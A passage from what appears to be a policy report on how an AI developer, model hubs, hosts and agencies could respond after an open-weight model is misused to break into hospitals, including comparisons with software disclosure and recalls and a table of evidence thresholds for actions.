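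If the attackers are renting their machine and the agency traces it to a cloud company, the agency can ask the company to preserve the data and shut the machine down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown. If the machine is in someone's house, police will have to find it and get legal authority to seize it.

In week 1, the developer asks the hub to remove the derivative, mainly to keep other groups from getting it. The developer leaves the original model online because withdrawing it would disrupt lawful users without affecting the attackers' copy. It also begins testing its unreleased model and pays for a security team to help small hospitals act on the warning.

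The attackers may still have a working model by day 30, but the response can reduce the harm they do. Suppose they attack one hospital a day and break into 20 percent of them, or six in 30 days. A warning that halves their success rate would prevent about 2.8 break-ins if hospitals acted on it after day 2, but only 1.5 if they acted after day 15. The developer must then use the test results and the agency's findings to decide whether to release its next model. It should also tell the public which parts of the response worked, even if nobody has identified the attackers.

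### Comparisons with software flaws and product recalls

Software companies have a well-established way of handling security flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company confirms it and prepares a patch, and both then publish the details so that users can update. Researchers often allow 90 days before publication. AI developers could copy parts of this process, including a public address for reports, prompt acknowledgement and an agreed publication date. A shared identifier for each harmful derivative would also help hubs, hosts and investigators confirm that they are discussing the same file.

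The comparison with software vulnerabilities fails because the person who would have to install the patch is the attacker, whereas people who install software updates usually want protection. The hospital cannot patch a model on someone else's computer. Keeping the misuse secret for 90 days would also make little sense, because no fix is coming for the attackers' copy, though a delay of a few days might help hosts and hospitals prepare. If the model broke in through a flaw in the hospital's own software, the normal disclosure process works for that flaw, and repairing it would also stop other attackers from using it.

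Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* uses the word "recall" for policies on when to stop hosting a model or change its licence. A car recall can do more than stop sales, because the carmaker can find owners through registration records, most owners want working brakes, and each repair takes a faulty car off the road. A model's developer has no complete list of who has copies, attackers want the dangerous version, and deleting one copy leaves all the others intact.

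Recalls are better suited to lawful businesses. If a company built a hospital appointment system on a model that was later found to leak patients' details, it would have strong reason to read a recall notice and install a safer version. If the download was gated, registration records could help the developer contact the company.

### How much depends on choices before release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every action before release matters more because publishing weights is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute similarly considers filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to a model two of the most important measures, and a developer should do both before publishing. These ratings are its researchers' best guesses, but they make sense because a choice made before release affects every copy, including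 those nobody will ever find.

But a developer might test a model carefully and still miss the use that causes harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people may discover ways to make a model more capable after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* also says that existing tests do not yet give developers enough confidence to justify holding a model back.

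Others see more scope for action after release. Tse and colleagues say the main remaining options are to act through distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want stronger safeguards and release standards before a model is published, along with better security for critical infrastructure and stricter screening of DNA orders.

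Open-weight models can also help with defence. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July 2026 letter, saying that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use, according to CBS News. Many of these companies profit from open models, but Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in supports their argument.

The type of harm determines whether the decision to release the model or the response afterward matters more. If someone could use a model to start a pandemic, even a good response in the first week might come far too late, so the release decision would matter most. Fraud and attacks on hospitals happen repeatedly, so each day of an effective response can prevent more of them. The developer still benefits from preparing before release, because writing a response plan during an attack will delay the response by days.

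### What to arrange in advance

The developer needs a monitored address for outside reports and named contacts at the main hubs, hosts and cyber agencies. Each organisation should know how to verify an urgent request, since a competitor or criminal could forge one to get a lawful model removed. Contracts with hosts should specify when the developer can ask them to block a model and which customers need a fallback.

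The developer, hubs and hosts should also agree on what evidence each action requires. Partnership on AI recommends standard reporting forms and suggests that hubs list the licences they consider clear enough to enforce. The evidence required should depend on how much damage a mistake would cause:

| Action | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
| Save logs | A credible report with approximate dates |
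| Suspend an account | Logs that connect the account to the attack |
| Remove a derivative | A matching hash or weights, and evidence that it breaks the hub's rules |
| Block a model for all customers | Misuse through several accounts, or little sign of lawful use |
| Name the attackers publicly | Confirmation from the agency investigating them |

Someone must have authority to act at night or when senior managers are away. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Amazon gives its customer service staff a similar power to withdraw defective products. A model developer could let the security officer on duty send evidence to an agency, suspend accounts on the company's own service and ask outside hosts to do the same. Senior managers could keep the power to withdraw the original model or delay the next one. Regular drills would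 show whether the contacts answer and whether staff know what they may do without permission.

The developer should also decide in advance what it will publish and when. A report after 30 days could give the model version, the date the developer learned of the misuse, each request it made to a hub or host, and the response. It could leave out victims' names and details that would help another attacker. It should also state whether and how the incident changed the next model.
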